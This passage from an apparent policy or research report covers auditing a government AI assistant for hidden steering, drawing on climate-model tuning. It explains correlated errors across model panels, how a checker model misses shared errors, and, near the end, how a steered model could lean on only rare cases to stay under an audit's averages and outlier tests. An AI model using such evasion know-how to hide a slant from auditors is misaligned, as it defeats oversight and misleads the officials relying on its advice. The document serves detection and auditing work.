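Auditors have a further reason to avoid a formula that rewards difference, because a steered model differs from the others and would gain influence. If the ministry wants a combined recommendation from its panel, it can count each group of obviously related models as one vote and give every vote equal weight.

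### The effective number of models

Language models have at least as much in common as climate models. Their developers collect much of the same public text, use similar methods, and sometimes train on another model's output. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

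Models can be expected to share some wrong answers, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. It is harder to explain away the overlap between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An auditor who went by company names would have counted them as separate models.

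The other finding is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for factors such as a shared developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. The reasons for leaving weak models out of a panel still hold, but a panel of only the best models may contain less independent information.

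*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how much information a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The correlation between two models' errors (φ) averaged 0.391.

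The effective number of models follows from this correlation. Suppose that each of k models has errors with variance σ², and that any two models' errors have correlation φ. The average error of the panel then has this variance:

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) ÷ k

The average of n fully independent models would have a variance of σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be as informative as the panel:

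n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli's panel of nine models is equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent models. With no correlation the number would be 9, and with perfect correlation it would be 1. Extra models add very little. At the same correlation, 24 models would be equivalent to 2.4 independent ones, and no panel could exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, however many models it had.

Unanimous answers were less reliable than they looked. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that they would have been wrong on about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, so adding the other eight models barely improved accuracy.

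Obvious remedies did not help much. Kohli tried keeping only the best model from each developer, which lowered the effective number to 1.93. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike. Giving better models more weight, or using other established ways to combine votes, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel had lost through correlation. (One less stable method did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another.)

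Many of Kohli's items were ambiguous, and a model counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with most of the people. That might have made the models look more alike than they are. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

Pennell and Reichler did a similar calculation in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011). They found that 24 climate models were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent ones, and that models from different centres also overlapped.

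The closest evidence to policy work comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and covered subjects including geopolitics, economics and health. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For three models, the formula above gives an effective number of 1.2.

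That correlation probably overstates how alike the models' reasoning was. If two forecasters independently give an event a 50% chance and it happens, they both miss by 50 points in the same direction because the event was hard to predict. Spiro's comparison figure for people, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from other research, so the gap between people and models is uncertain too. Still, all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, and bad luck is unlikely to explain that.

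| Panel | Members | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models simulating the twentieth century (Pennell and Reichler) | 24 | 7.5 to 9 |
| Language models on three reading and reasoning tests (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| People on the same three tests (Kohli) | 10 | 4.0 to 5.8 |
| Language models forecasting events (calculated from Spiro's correlation) | 3 | 1.2 |

The rows use different tasks and different measures of error, so small differences between them mean little. Kohli did not follow ten particular people, so the figure for people is an estimate from pooled labels. But in every row the panel is equivalent to well under its nominal number of independent members, and people have the same problem to a lesser degree.

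Correlated judgements matter for the people whom the models assess. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Careful human recruiters might also have rejected some of these applicants as poor candidates. But a firm that applied for support from several departments could face the same problem if each department used a different model and thought its decision was independent.

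Similarity between models can also distort an audit's scoring. In Goel and colleagues' tests, models used as graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. The ministry already plans to use a grader from outside its panel. It should also check that the grader doesn't share many mistakes with any of the nine models, and have people score a sample of the answers.

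### False agreement

Officials may use a second model to check the first. If the models disagree, officials know to look more closely, but they get no warning when both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this "false agreement" and show what determines how often it happens.

Let p1 be the share of false claims that the first model accepts, p2 the share that the second accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. If the errors were independent, the models would both accept a false claim with probability p1 × p2. Correlation adds the covariance of the two errors, which is ρ times their standard deviations. An event that happens with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the rate of false agreement is:

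FA = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

Suppose the ministry's assistant accepts 10% of false claims about companies and a second model accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the assistant accepts 100. If the two models' errors were independent, the second model would accept 5 of those 100, a false agreement rate of 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.26 between their errors, the rate is 0.005 + 0.26 × 0.300 × 0.218, or 2.2%, so both models accept 22 of the false claims. At most, both could accept 50, if the assistant shares all of the second model's errors.

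The 0.26 is the average correlation Gorbett and colleagues found between models from different families (lines of related models). They measured it with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The models' written answers had a similar correlation, about 0.25 across all pairs.

For two models from the same family, the probes gave 0.36. In the ministry's example, that would raise false agreement from 2.2% to 2.9%, so choosing a checker from another family would stop only 7 more false claims in 1,000. The measured benefit was also small. Across 15 open-weight models and five datasets, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them with one kind of probe, and slightly higher between families with another. A more accurate checker would usually help more than one from a different company.

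Error rates in real policy work may be much higher than in this example. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access. The best answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and the worst 57.7%. Even if those two models made independent mistakes, both would be wrong on about 4% of the questions.

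The ministry can't calculate false agreement from the formula unless it knows which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution, which they call the consistency floor. The auditor writes claims in opposing pairs, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one claim in each pair is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both claims have accepted the same false one. The auditor can count these cases without knowing which claims are false.

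In one example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. The floor on the rate of false agreement is therefore 6%, while the real rate is 10%.

The other 4 pairs contain errors that the check can't detect. In the simplest case, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. Each model is consistent, and no further analysis of the same answers can expose the flip, because the answers would be identical if the other claim were the true one.

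The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends heavily on the models. In written answers it was 71% to 98%, partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for that tendency, the share fell to between 30% and 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the floor could establish only that at least 2% to 11% were.

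The ministry could use this check on factual statements in its appraisals. One pair might be "Firm A has more debt than Firm B" and "Firm B has more debt than Firm A". If the assistant and the checker both accept both statements, officials know without opening the accounts that neither system is reliable on the firms' debts. The check would not work if the debts were equal, because neither statement would be true.

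The check is much less useful against steering. A model deliberately trained to favour Firm A would answer yes when asked whether Firm A is the safer borrower and no when asked whether Firm B is. Those answers are consistent, and if the checker had the same bias, the result would be a shared flip. To find it, the ministry would have to check a sample of claims, including some on which every model agreed, against an independent source such as audited accounts.

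### When similar models help an audit

These studies measured unintentional errors, mostly on exam questions and language exercises, and none looked for steering. Nobody knows whether the same correlations hold for advice on loan guarantees. Any account of how similarity between models affects an audit is therefore partly inference.

One effect is helpful. The more alike the honest models are, the easier it is to see a steered one. In the outlier test described earlier, the other eight models' average gaps had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a suspect named in advance needed a lead of 3.8 points to stand out. If the standard deviation were 0.75, a lead of 1.9 points would be enough. At 3 points, it would take 7.5. (To get down to 0.75, the ministry would need more than 400 pairs of questions, because sampling error alone would produce a spread of about 1 point.)

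A low effective number doesn't by itself invalidate the outlier test. If all nine models, including the assistant, mildly prefer Firm A because they were trained on the same press coverage, that preference cancels out when the ministry compares them. Similarity between models makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right, but it can make it easier to detect a model that someone has changed.

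Uneven similarity is more of a problem. If the eight comparison models are really four pairs of nearly identical models, the ministry has something closer to four models than eight. With four, a suspect needs a lead of 5.3 points, so the assistant's lead of 5 points would no longer be enough.

Closely related models can also cast false suspicion on another model. If seven of the eight come from one ancestor, they will have almost the same gap, and a model with a different history may fall far outside their narrow range even if nothing is wrong with it. A supplier accused on that evidence could fairly reply that its model stood out only because it was unrelated to the others.

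The ministry can check whether any of the nine models are related before it runs the test. It could give them all several hundred factual questions with known answers, on subjects unrelated to the two firms, and compare their wrong answers pair by pair. Two models whose wrong answers match far more often than those of other pairs with similar accuracy may share an ancestor, whatever their developers have disclosed. Masson and Knutti did roughly this with climate models. The ministry can then average closely related models into one entry and repeat the outlier test.

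### Steering from a common source

Similarity between models can also hide steering. If the same steering affected every model in the panel, none would stand out.

This could happen in several ways. Someone could fill the public web with slanted text, as mentioned earlier, or steer a popular open-weight model on which other companies build their products. Steering could also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on answers written by another (the teacher). If the teacher favours Firm A, its students may learn to favour it too, and their developers may not know. How much of the slant would survive is uncertain, but it probably depends on how many of the teacher's answers concern battery firms or similar subjects.

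A principal might prefer this route because one change would affect many products, and comparing them with each other would be less likely to reveal it. But the route would be harder to control, because the principal couldn't be sure which developers would use the data or whether their later training would remove the effect.

Suppose all nine models favour Firm A by 6 points because of a common source. The assistant's lead over the others is zero, so the outlier test finds nothing. The simpler test, which checks whether each model treats the two firms alike, still works because every model's gap is far from zero. The ministry would know that its entire panel leaned towards Firm A, though not why. It shouldn't treat the nine results as separate confirmations that Firm A is better.

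Paired questions have an advantage over a comparison of general opinions because they can reveal a slant that all the models share. When only the firm's name changes, the ministry can measure each model's gap against zero, whatever the other models answer. PowerBench swapped the countries in each request and found a lean shared by American and Chinese models. Where questions can't be paired, as with the railway and the motorway, a slant common to the whole panel may go unnoticed.

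If steering reached only part of the panel, it would leave a more useful pattern. Suppose the assistant and four of the other eight models learned from the same steered teacher and each has a gap of 6 points, while the remaining four each have a gap of 1 point. The average for the other eight is 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 even if the models within each group are identical. The assistant's gap is 2.5 points above that average, which is far too small a difference to stand out.

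But if the ministry sorts the models by ancestry, it will see that every model on one branch favours Firm A by 6 points and every model on the other by 1 point. It can then ask what the models on the first branch have in common, and whether they already had the 6-point gap before they began learning from the teacher's answers. The gap could have an innocent cause here too. For example, the teacher might have learned from business news in a country where Firm A is well known.

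If models from every branch lean equally, their ancestry doesn't help explain the lean. The ministry could look for a model whose training data ends before the suspected campaign began, but an old model may also lack real news about the firms. Spiro raises another possibility, that models inherit biases people already had. Human forecasters before ChatGPT's launch leaned too far one way on largely the same subjects as the models did, although this comparison covered only five subject areas. If bankers and journalists have long overrated Firm A, every model trained on their writing may overrate it too, without anyone having steered it.

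Asking more models of the same kind would not show which of these explanations is right. A credit analyst who works from the two firms' accounts, without seeing the models' answers or the press coverage, would give the ministry an opinion from a different source. If the analyst finds Firm A no safer than Firm B, the agreement of nine models is a poor reason to overrule that finding.

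## Tracing differences to tuning choices

Suppose the ministry has confirmed that its assistant favours Firm A by 6 points and that the other models favour it by about 1, but doesn't know why. Tuning is an obvious place to look, because it is deliberate and outsiders often know little about it. Climate modellers have had the same trouble with each other's models.

### How climate models are tuned

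Clouds are smaller than a climate model's grid cells, so the model uses approximate formulas, called parameterizations, to estimate their overall effect in each cell. The formulas contain numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as the rate at which rising cloudy air mixes with the air around it. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes how modellers choose these numbers so that the model's output comes acceptably close to selected observations. They tune individual formulas first, then whole components such as the atmosphere, and finally the complete model.

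Nearly all groups tune their models so that the planet loses about as much energy to space as it receives from the sun. Otherwise, the simulated climate drifts. An error of 1 watt per square metre in this balance typically shifts a model's average temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, and that figure is uncertain by several watts, so a small change to the clouds is enough to restore the balance. Some groups change how fast ice crystals fall. Faster-falling crystals leave fewer ice clouds, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat.

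Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 said they adjusted parameters to obtain the properties they wanted. The energy balance at the top of the atmosphere was a decisive target for 70% of the centres, and average surface temperature for 26%. Centres most often adjusted the formulas for clouds and convection, which they also thought most likely to cause errors. Every centre agreed at least somewhat that tuning was justified, but the respondents were groups attending a meeting about tuning.

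Climate modelling centres disagreed about whether to use twentieth-century warming when tuning their models. It was a very important or decisive consideration for 35% of the centres, while 30% would not consider it at all during development. Some modellers want to keep the temperature record as an independent test, and others think it is too valuable to ignore. Anyone comparing the models needs to know which centres tuned to past warming, because a close match is much weaker evidence for a model if its developers adjusted it to produce that match.

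That information was hard to find. CMIP5, the phase before CMIP6, did not require groups to document their tuning, and at best they described it in their own papers. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers saw tuning as tinkering that didn't deserve space in a journal, and that some may have feared helping people who reject climate projections make their case. A post on RealClimate disputes that this fear was widespread, since papers and the blog had discussed tuning for years, but agrees that the details were hard to collect and compare.

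CMIP7's required documentation may not show what each modelling group tuned, or towards what. CMIP's *Registering a new item in the EMD* describes a record of each model's grids, components and how they are coupled. The specification, *Essential Model Documentation (EMD)* (2025), calls this record a high-level description and refers readers to other publications for more detail. Analysts will probably still have to search those publications for tuning choices.

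### A model that warmed by 7°C

The best-documented case of tuning comes from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. After submitting their model to CMIP5, the institute's developers found programming errors that affected clouds and energy conservation. They finished a corrected version of the atmospheric component in October 2013 and soon discovered that its climate sensitivity had roughly doubled, from 3.5 to about 7°C. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes how the developers responded.

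The warming came from the loss of low clouds over the tropical oceans, which reflect sunlight. In the corrected model these clouds disappeared quickly as the climate warmed, so the planet absorbed more sunlight and warmed further. In most other respects the model was good. Mauritsen wrote in a comment on the RealClimate post that it had smaller biases than any earlier model from the institute. But he and his colleagues expected it to warm about twice as much as the real planet had over the period of measurements. Even its predecessor had warmed too much.

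They didn't want to put the programming errors back, so they decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3°C instead. At one difficult stage they discussed accepting anything up to 4°C, and they would probably have rejected a model below 2°C.

Measuring a model's sensitivity normally takes a 150-year simulation with quadrupled carbon dioxide, after a preparatory run that can last for months of real time. The team needed something faster. They ran the atmosphere alone twice, once with observed sea temperatures, as in AMIP, and once with the whole sea surface 4°C warmer. Comparing the two runs shows how much extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, a quantity called λ. They then scaled the known sensitivity of the old model:

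new sensitivity ≈ old sensitivity × (old λ ÷ new λ)

A planet that loses less extra energy per degree of warming has to warm more before its energy balance recovers. In the corrected model, this loss per degree (λ) was about half the old value, which doubles the warming from 3.5°C to about 7°C. Ten simulated years were more than enough, and both runs could finish overnight.

By far the most effective adjustment was to how much shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air. With weak mixing, rising air keeps its buoyancy, climbs higher and rains out more of its water. Little moisture stays between 1 and 3 kilometres up, and almost all low cloud layers form in the lowest kilometre, where the air dries out as the climate warms. With stronger mixing, more moisture reaches the air between 1 and 3 kilometres, and clouds form there too. Warming then removes some cloud from the lower layer and adds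 some to the upper one, so the planet's reflectiveness changes less.

Strengthening the mixing removed most of the extra sensitivity, but later changes to the model pushed the estimate back up to nearly 5°C. A full simulation gave 4.8°C, so the shortcut was working well. The team found other settings that lowered the sensitivity but made other parts of the simulation worse. One version had sea ice that was too thin and too little rain on tropical land. The final compromise had a sensitivity of about 2.8°C, and on average its simulations of the past follow the observed warming very closely.

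The 7°C version would probably have stood out in an intercomparison, but it never entered one. The final value of 2.8°C lies well inside the range of 2.0 to 4.5°C that Tebaldi and Knutti gave for the models of their time, so it would not have looked unusual. Outsiders know about the tuning because the modellers disclosed it. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2015) described it at a conference, in *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model*, more than four years before the full paper appeared.

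Other groups may have discarded or adjusted extreme models without saying so. If sensitivities varied at random between development projects, a few very high values should turn up, but the CMIP3 and CMIP5 collections contain fewer than expected. Mauritsen and Roeckner say their own experience supports this explanation, but they can't tell how common the practice was, and the small number of models could also explain the shortage. Some of the agreement among a panel of AI models could likewise come from developers comparing their models with rivals' before release and correcting any that give odd answers.

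Climate scientists disagree about whether the tuning was proper. The RealClimate post says that avoiding 7°C was probably justified, because other evidence ruled out such a high value, but that tuning to a specific value was not. Mauritsen and Roeckner respond to a similar concern by saying that they were trying to match the observed warming, and that the sensitivity was only a means to do so. They also admit that they chose 3°C based on their experience as of 2014, without elaborate analysis. Either way, this model is not independent evidence that the true sensitivity is near 3°C, because its developers aimed for that number.

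### Compensating errors

The Hamburg group could have matched the record in another way. Aerosols from air pollution cool the planet by an uncertain amount, so a model that is too sensitive to greenhouse gases can still reproduce past warming if its aerosols cool too strongly. A simple equation, which Hourdin and colleagues give in slightly different notation, shows how:

warming so far ≈ F ÷ (κ + λ)

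F is the net heating from greenhouse gases and aerosols, κ is the heat that the deep ocean takes up per degree of warming, and λ is again the extra energy lost to space per degree. Heating and cooling are in watts per square metre, and κ and λ are in watts per square metre per degree. The two models in this table are invented, but their values of κ and λ are within the range of real models.

| | Model X | Model Y |
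|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| κ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Heating from greenhouse gases so far | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Cooling from aerosols | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Warming so far | 2.0 ÷ 2.0 = 1.0°C | 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.0°C |
| Warming once greenhouse heating reaches 5.8 | 5.0 ÷ 2.0 = 2.5°C | 4.5 ÷ 1.5 = 3.0°C |

The models produce identical temperatures for the past, but their projections differ by half a degree. If air pollution also disappeared, the difference would grow to about 1 degree.

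Real models have shown signs of this. Hourdin and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Jeffrey Kiehl found that the more sensitive models in an earlier collection tended to have less net heating, so their past warming was more alike than it would otherwise have been. One possible explanation is that some groups tuned towards the temperature record, deliberately or not. Researchers have proposed others, and the pattern was less clear in CMIP5.

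A more detailed comparison can sometimes expose the compensation. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a simplified model to estimate how a sensitivity of 7°C would have changed their simulation of the past. With nothing else changed, the simulation would have warmed about 0.5°C too much. Raising the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre corrected the total warming, but made the simulated climate too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling had grown until the 1970s and then levelled off, while greenhouse heating kept rising, so the two effects could not cancel in every decade. Auditors have the same reason to look at results question by question. Two slants in a language model may cancel in the average over 400 pairs but still show up when the auditor separates large loans from small ones.

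Another option is to check the settings themselves against observations. Hourdin and colleagues give the example of an American model that warmed too little over the twentieth century. Its developers could make the warming more realistic by lowering the size at which cloud droplets turn into rain, but the size required was smaller than observations supported. This check has no direct equivalent for language models, because they have billions of numerical weights and there are no observations to compare any one weight with.

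Compensation also complicates repairs, because fixing an old error can make the results worse if modellers have tuned the model around it. Similarly, suppose the ministry's assistant had always favoured Firm A but also been biased against long-established companies, including Firm A, so that the two slants cancelled. If the supplier then removed the slant against older companies, a gap in Firm A's favour would appear. It would look like new steering, although the update was an honest correction and the lean towards Firm A already existed.

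Automated tuning makes it clearer that different settings can match observations equally well. Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues argue in *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 Climate Model with Machine-learning based Emulators* that manual tuning can't be independently reproduced because it depends on expert judgement. They instead run the model with randomly chosen settings, train a fast approximation of it on the results, and use the approximation to search for settings that fit the observations. They mention that an earlier project of this kind, on a French model, found a set of configurations as good as the hand-tuned one.

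### Whether anyone can locate the fault

In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that it is extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to trace a complex climate model's successes and failures to particular components. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons. The components affect each other continually while the model runs, so the output comes from all of them together. Programmers also add kludges, improvised fixes that suit the model at the time but may have limits nobody fully understands. Later components come to depend on earlier ones, including the kludges, which makes old choices hard to undo.

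Lenhard and Winsberg also pointed to AMIP's record. Its organisers had hoped to attribute each model's strengths and weaknesses to its components, but they conceded in their review at the end of the 1990s that many errors remained unexplained. By CMIP3, according to Lenhard and Winsberg, that aim had almost vanished from the plans. They concluded that models would continue to give different results and that policymakers should not wait for them to converge.

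Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues accept some of this but place much of the blame on how researchers use CMIP. They examined 280 papers based on CMIP5, published in six leading journals between 2012 and 2018. Of the 98 that tried to interpret the models' results, none looked at the details of the parameterizations. A typical paper on tropical rainfall compared rainfall with temperature and other outputs across the models but left out the formulas used to calculate the rainfall. Scientists who work on a single model are much better at explaining its behavior, because they can change its settings, simplify it or feed it different conditions and gradually learn why it behaves as it does.

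In this sample of 98 papers, which Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues sorted partly by their own judgement, nobody had looked closely for the faults. This doesn't prove that a closer look would have found them, but it weakens the inference that AMIP and CMIP's poor record reflects a limit on what anyone could find.

Successful diagnoses weaken it further. O'Loughlin describes how scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran a model nearly 300 times in different configurations to find out why it became too warm when they gave it new emissions data. They traced the main cause to the way the model formed clouds around aerosols. In an early AMIP study of 15 models, some implied that the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere. The researchers suspected the clouds, so they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones in their calculation.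 The calculated heat flow was then in the right direction.

Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that the clouds caused these errors only in combination with everything else, and that nobody has shown whether the clouds account for half of the error or all of it. O'Loughlin answers that this objection would apply to any diagnosis, and so would make the evidence from AMIP irrelevant too. An auditor can leave the matter open, because the ministry only needs to know whether its assistant would still favour Firm A without the supplier's additions.

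O'Loughlin thinks much of the difficulty comes from the size of modern intercomparisons. Dozens of models differ in many ways at once, and mostly only the people who built each model know how it was tuned. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", which was to change no more than one thing at a time. A multi-model comparison breaks that rule by design, so the ministry has to look for the cause by experimenting on the assistant itself.

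### What AI developers disclose

Developers of language models tend to publish more about how they want a model to behave than about how they trained it to do so.

| Document | What an auditor can learn | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results, known risks and an outline of the training | Most training examples, and the versions the developer rejected |
| Behaviour specification | The answers and conduct the developer is aiming for | Whether training achieved them, and any aims the developer did not state |
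| Published system prompt | The wording of the standing instructions | Instructions from other software, and everything the model learned in training |

Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, serve roughly the same purpose for a language model as a list of tuning targets does for a climate model. If a developer promises in its specification that the model will treat companies equally, a 6-point gap departs from the developer's own standard, and the ministry can complain without first proving that anyone intended the gap.

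Even so, disclosure can fail to reach the people who need it. xAI's record of prompts was incomplete, and Anthropic described a limit on Claude Fable 5 in a system card without notifying users. Few officials who draft loan appraisals will have read a system card.

Hourdin and colleagues recommend fuller records, in which modelling groups state what they tuned at each stage, which targets conflicted, whether they used twentieth-century warming in tuning, and where they had to push a setting to its limit. The ministry could put similar questions to its supplier. It should also ask to see rejected versions, because the Hamburg case could not be detected without one. If an early draft of the supplier's prompt treated the two firms alike and a later draft did not, the ministry should find out who asked for the change and why. A supplier with something to hide can leave that draft out, so the ministry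 is better off keeping its own dated copies of whatever the supplier delivers.

### Testing a suspected cause

The ministry has access to the language model underneath its assistant, so it can test the supplier's additions without relying on the supplier's account of them. Suppose there are two, a system prompt and a library of documents that the assistant consults. The ministry runs the 400 pairs with each combination and gets these average gaps in Firm A's favour:

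| | Without the supplier's documents | With the supplier's documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the supplier's prompt** | 1 point | 2 points |
| **With the supplier's prompt** | 2 points | 6 points |

The underlying model is no more partial than the rest of the panel, so the developer is probably not the cause. The supplier's prompt and documents each add only 1 point when used alone, which could be chance if each average has a standard error of 1 point, but together they add 5. This could happen if the prompt told the model to give great weight to a firm's record of delivering on time, and the documents described Firm A's record at length but hardly mentioned Firm B's.

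This is a small example of the difficulty Lenhard and Winsberg describe. Removing the prompt from the full assistant lowers the gap by 4 points, and so does removing the documents. Together these effects add up to 8 points, but the increase was only 5, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them. The ministry can still fix the problem by changing either one, and it knows to ask the supplier about both. If it had only tried adding the prompt alone, it would have seen almost no effect and learned less. Testing three suspected causes would take eight combinations, or 6,400 answers before repeats, which is manageable.

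Comparing versions over time is a similar experiment that uses changes the developer has already made. If the gap was 1 point in March and 6 in June, something changed in between, but it may have been one of many changes. Even a single known change may not have created the slant, because it can reveal an older one by removing the opposite slant that cancelled it, as described earlier. The ministry should use the dates to narrow down the possible causes, then test the individual changes where it can.

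If the underlying model itself has a 6-point gap, the cause lies in its training, and the strongest test is to repeat part of that training. Suppose investigators suspect 20,000 examples about manufacturing companies that the developer bought from a contractor. The developer could return to the base model and repeat the post-training several times with those examples and several times with 20,000 comparable ones from another source. Each version needs several runs because training results vary by chance. Replacing the examples is better than deleting them, because a smaller amount of training could itself change the answers. If the gap is consistently near 6 points with the contractor's examples and near 1 point with the replacements, the contractor's examples caused it. If it stays at 6 either way, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps in the original training data.

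Hourdin and colleagues asked climate groups for something close to this: two or more versions of a model that differ only in tuning. The RealClimate post supports a similar proposal. An AI developer could reasonably object to the cost. If the model is closed, the ministry would also have to trust the developer to run the experiment honestly.

A cheaper approach is to train an open-weight model on the suspected examples and see whether it begins to favour Firm A. The Hamburg group similarly used overnight runs in place of a much slower experiment. The group later confirmed an estimate with a full simulation, but the ministry might never be able to confirm its own result. A positive result would show that the examples can produce such a gap, but not that they did so in the assistant's model. A negative result would also be weak evidence, because the two models might respond differently to the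 same examples.

Even a perfect retraining experiment identifies only what caused the gap. It can't show whether the contractor wrote the examples to help Firm A or merely copied them from a trade magazine that praised the company.

### When a value-laden choice counts as steering

Some tuning choices depend on values even when nobody is trying to help a particular firm. Winsberg, partly in work with the philosopher Justin Biddle, argued that this is unavoidable in climate modelling. Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* reconstructs the argument. Scientists estimate the probability of future changes from the spread of their models' projections, and that spread depends on choices made while building the models. When the evidence leaves several options open, as it often does, modellers choose partly by asking which errors would do more harm or which predictions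 matter most to society. For example, they prioritise surface temperature and drought over the height of a pressure level in the upper air. Nobody can remove the influence of these choices afterwards, because there are too many, some are decades old, and they interact. The published probabilities therefore partly reflect social values.

Parker makes two objections, and grants that neither defeats the argument completely. The first is that when evidence doesn't settle a choice, practical convenience may settle it instead of social values. A group might add one process to its model before another because it already has the code or the expertise. The second is that scientists don't know enough to justify precise probabilities. The IPCC often uses broad categories, such as "likely" for anything from 66% to 100%, and a different choice in model development will change the category less often than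 it would change a precise probability.

If Winsberg is even partly right, hardly any model is free of values, so their presence can't be enough to condemn one. Undorf, Pulkkinen and colleagues (2022), in *How do value-judgements enter model-based assessments of climate sensitivity?*, report that philosophers increasingly regard value-free science as neither possible nor desirable. They see a serious problem when values direct research towards a predetermined conclusion. Philosophers have proposed several tests of legitimacy, including whether the research has a proper aim, whether the people affected had a say, and whether the scientists disclosed their judgements. Undorf and colleagues find that these standards need more work before climate scientists can apply them widely.

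The loan guarantees raise a choice of this kind, because a developer has to decide how cautious its model should be with public money. If the model is too generous, the government loses £50 million when a firm fails, and if it is too strict, a sound factory and its 600 jobs may never exist. Which mistake is worse is a value judgment, so a developer that trains its model to be cautious has put taxpayers' interests ahead of job seekers'. This can count as steering, but it is acceptable if the ministry knows about it and can ask for something else, as with a minister's published preference for shorter commutes. If nobody tells the ministry, the steering is hidden, even if the developer had good reasons for it.

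Suppose instead that the developer chose the cautious setting because Firm B is newer and riskier on paper, and would therefore lose more from it than Firm A. The training and every answer could be identical. The difference would appear only in the developer's records, which might show, for instance, that staff had tried several levels of caution and kept the one that put Firm A furthest ahead. A developer that used an archive of business news because it already had a licence for it, as in Parker's example of convenience, has not steered the advice, even if the archive favours Firm A. The ministry would still need to correct the advice, but it would have no reason to accuse anyone of steering it.

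By the same reasoning, the Hamburg modellers' choice looks like tuning. They judged the model against a temperature record they could not alter, and they published what they had done. If they had not disclosed it, the model's output would have been the same, but other scientists might have treated its excellent match with past warming as an independent success.

Parker's point about precision also suggests that the assistant could give officials only "support", "borderline" or "oppose". Many small tuning choices would then no longer affect the advice, since scores of 76 and 70 would both mean support. Near a boundary, a 6-point lean could still turn a borderline case into a recommendation. The auditor should keep using the full scores, because the three categories would hide much of the gap that the audit is meant to measure.

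## Testing for steering meant to stay hidden

The ministry noticed the assistant's 6-point gap because the lean appeared across the whole set of 400 pairs. A supplier that expected an audit would more likely use conditional steering, limited to the few answers it cares about most, such as advice on unusually large loans.

### Why rare steering escapes an average

Suppose the assistant raises Firm A's score by 30 points, easily enough to change a recommendation, but only on 1% of pairs. In a set of 400, that is 4 pairs, and the average gap rises by 0.3 points (30 × 0.01). The standard error is 1 point, so the ministry couldn't tell this from chance. It would need about 40,000 pairs to reduce the standard error to 0.1 points. Even then, the outlier test wouldn't flag the assistant, because unsteered models already differ by more than 0.3 points.

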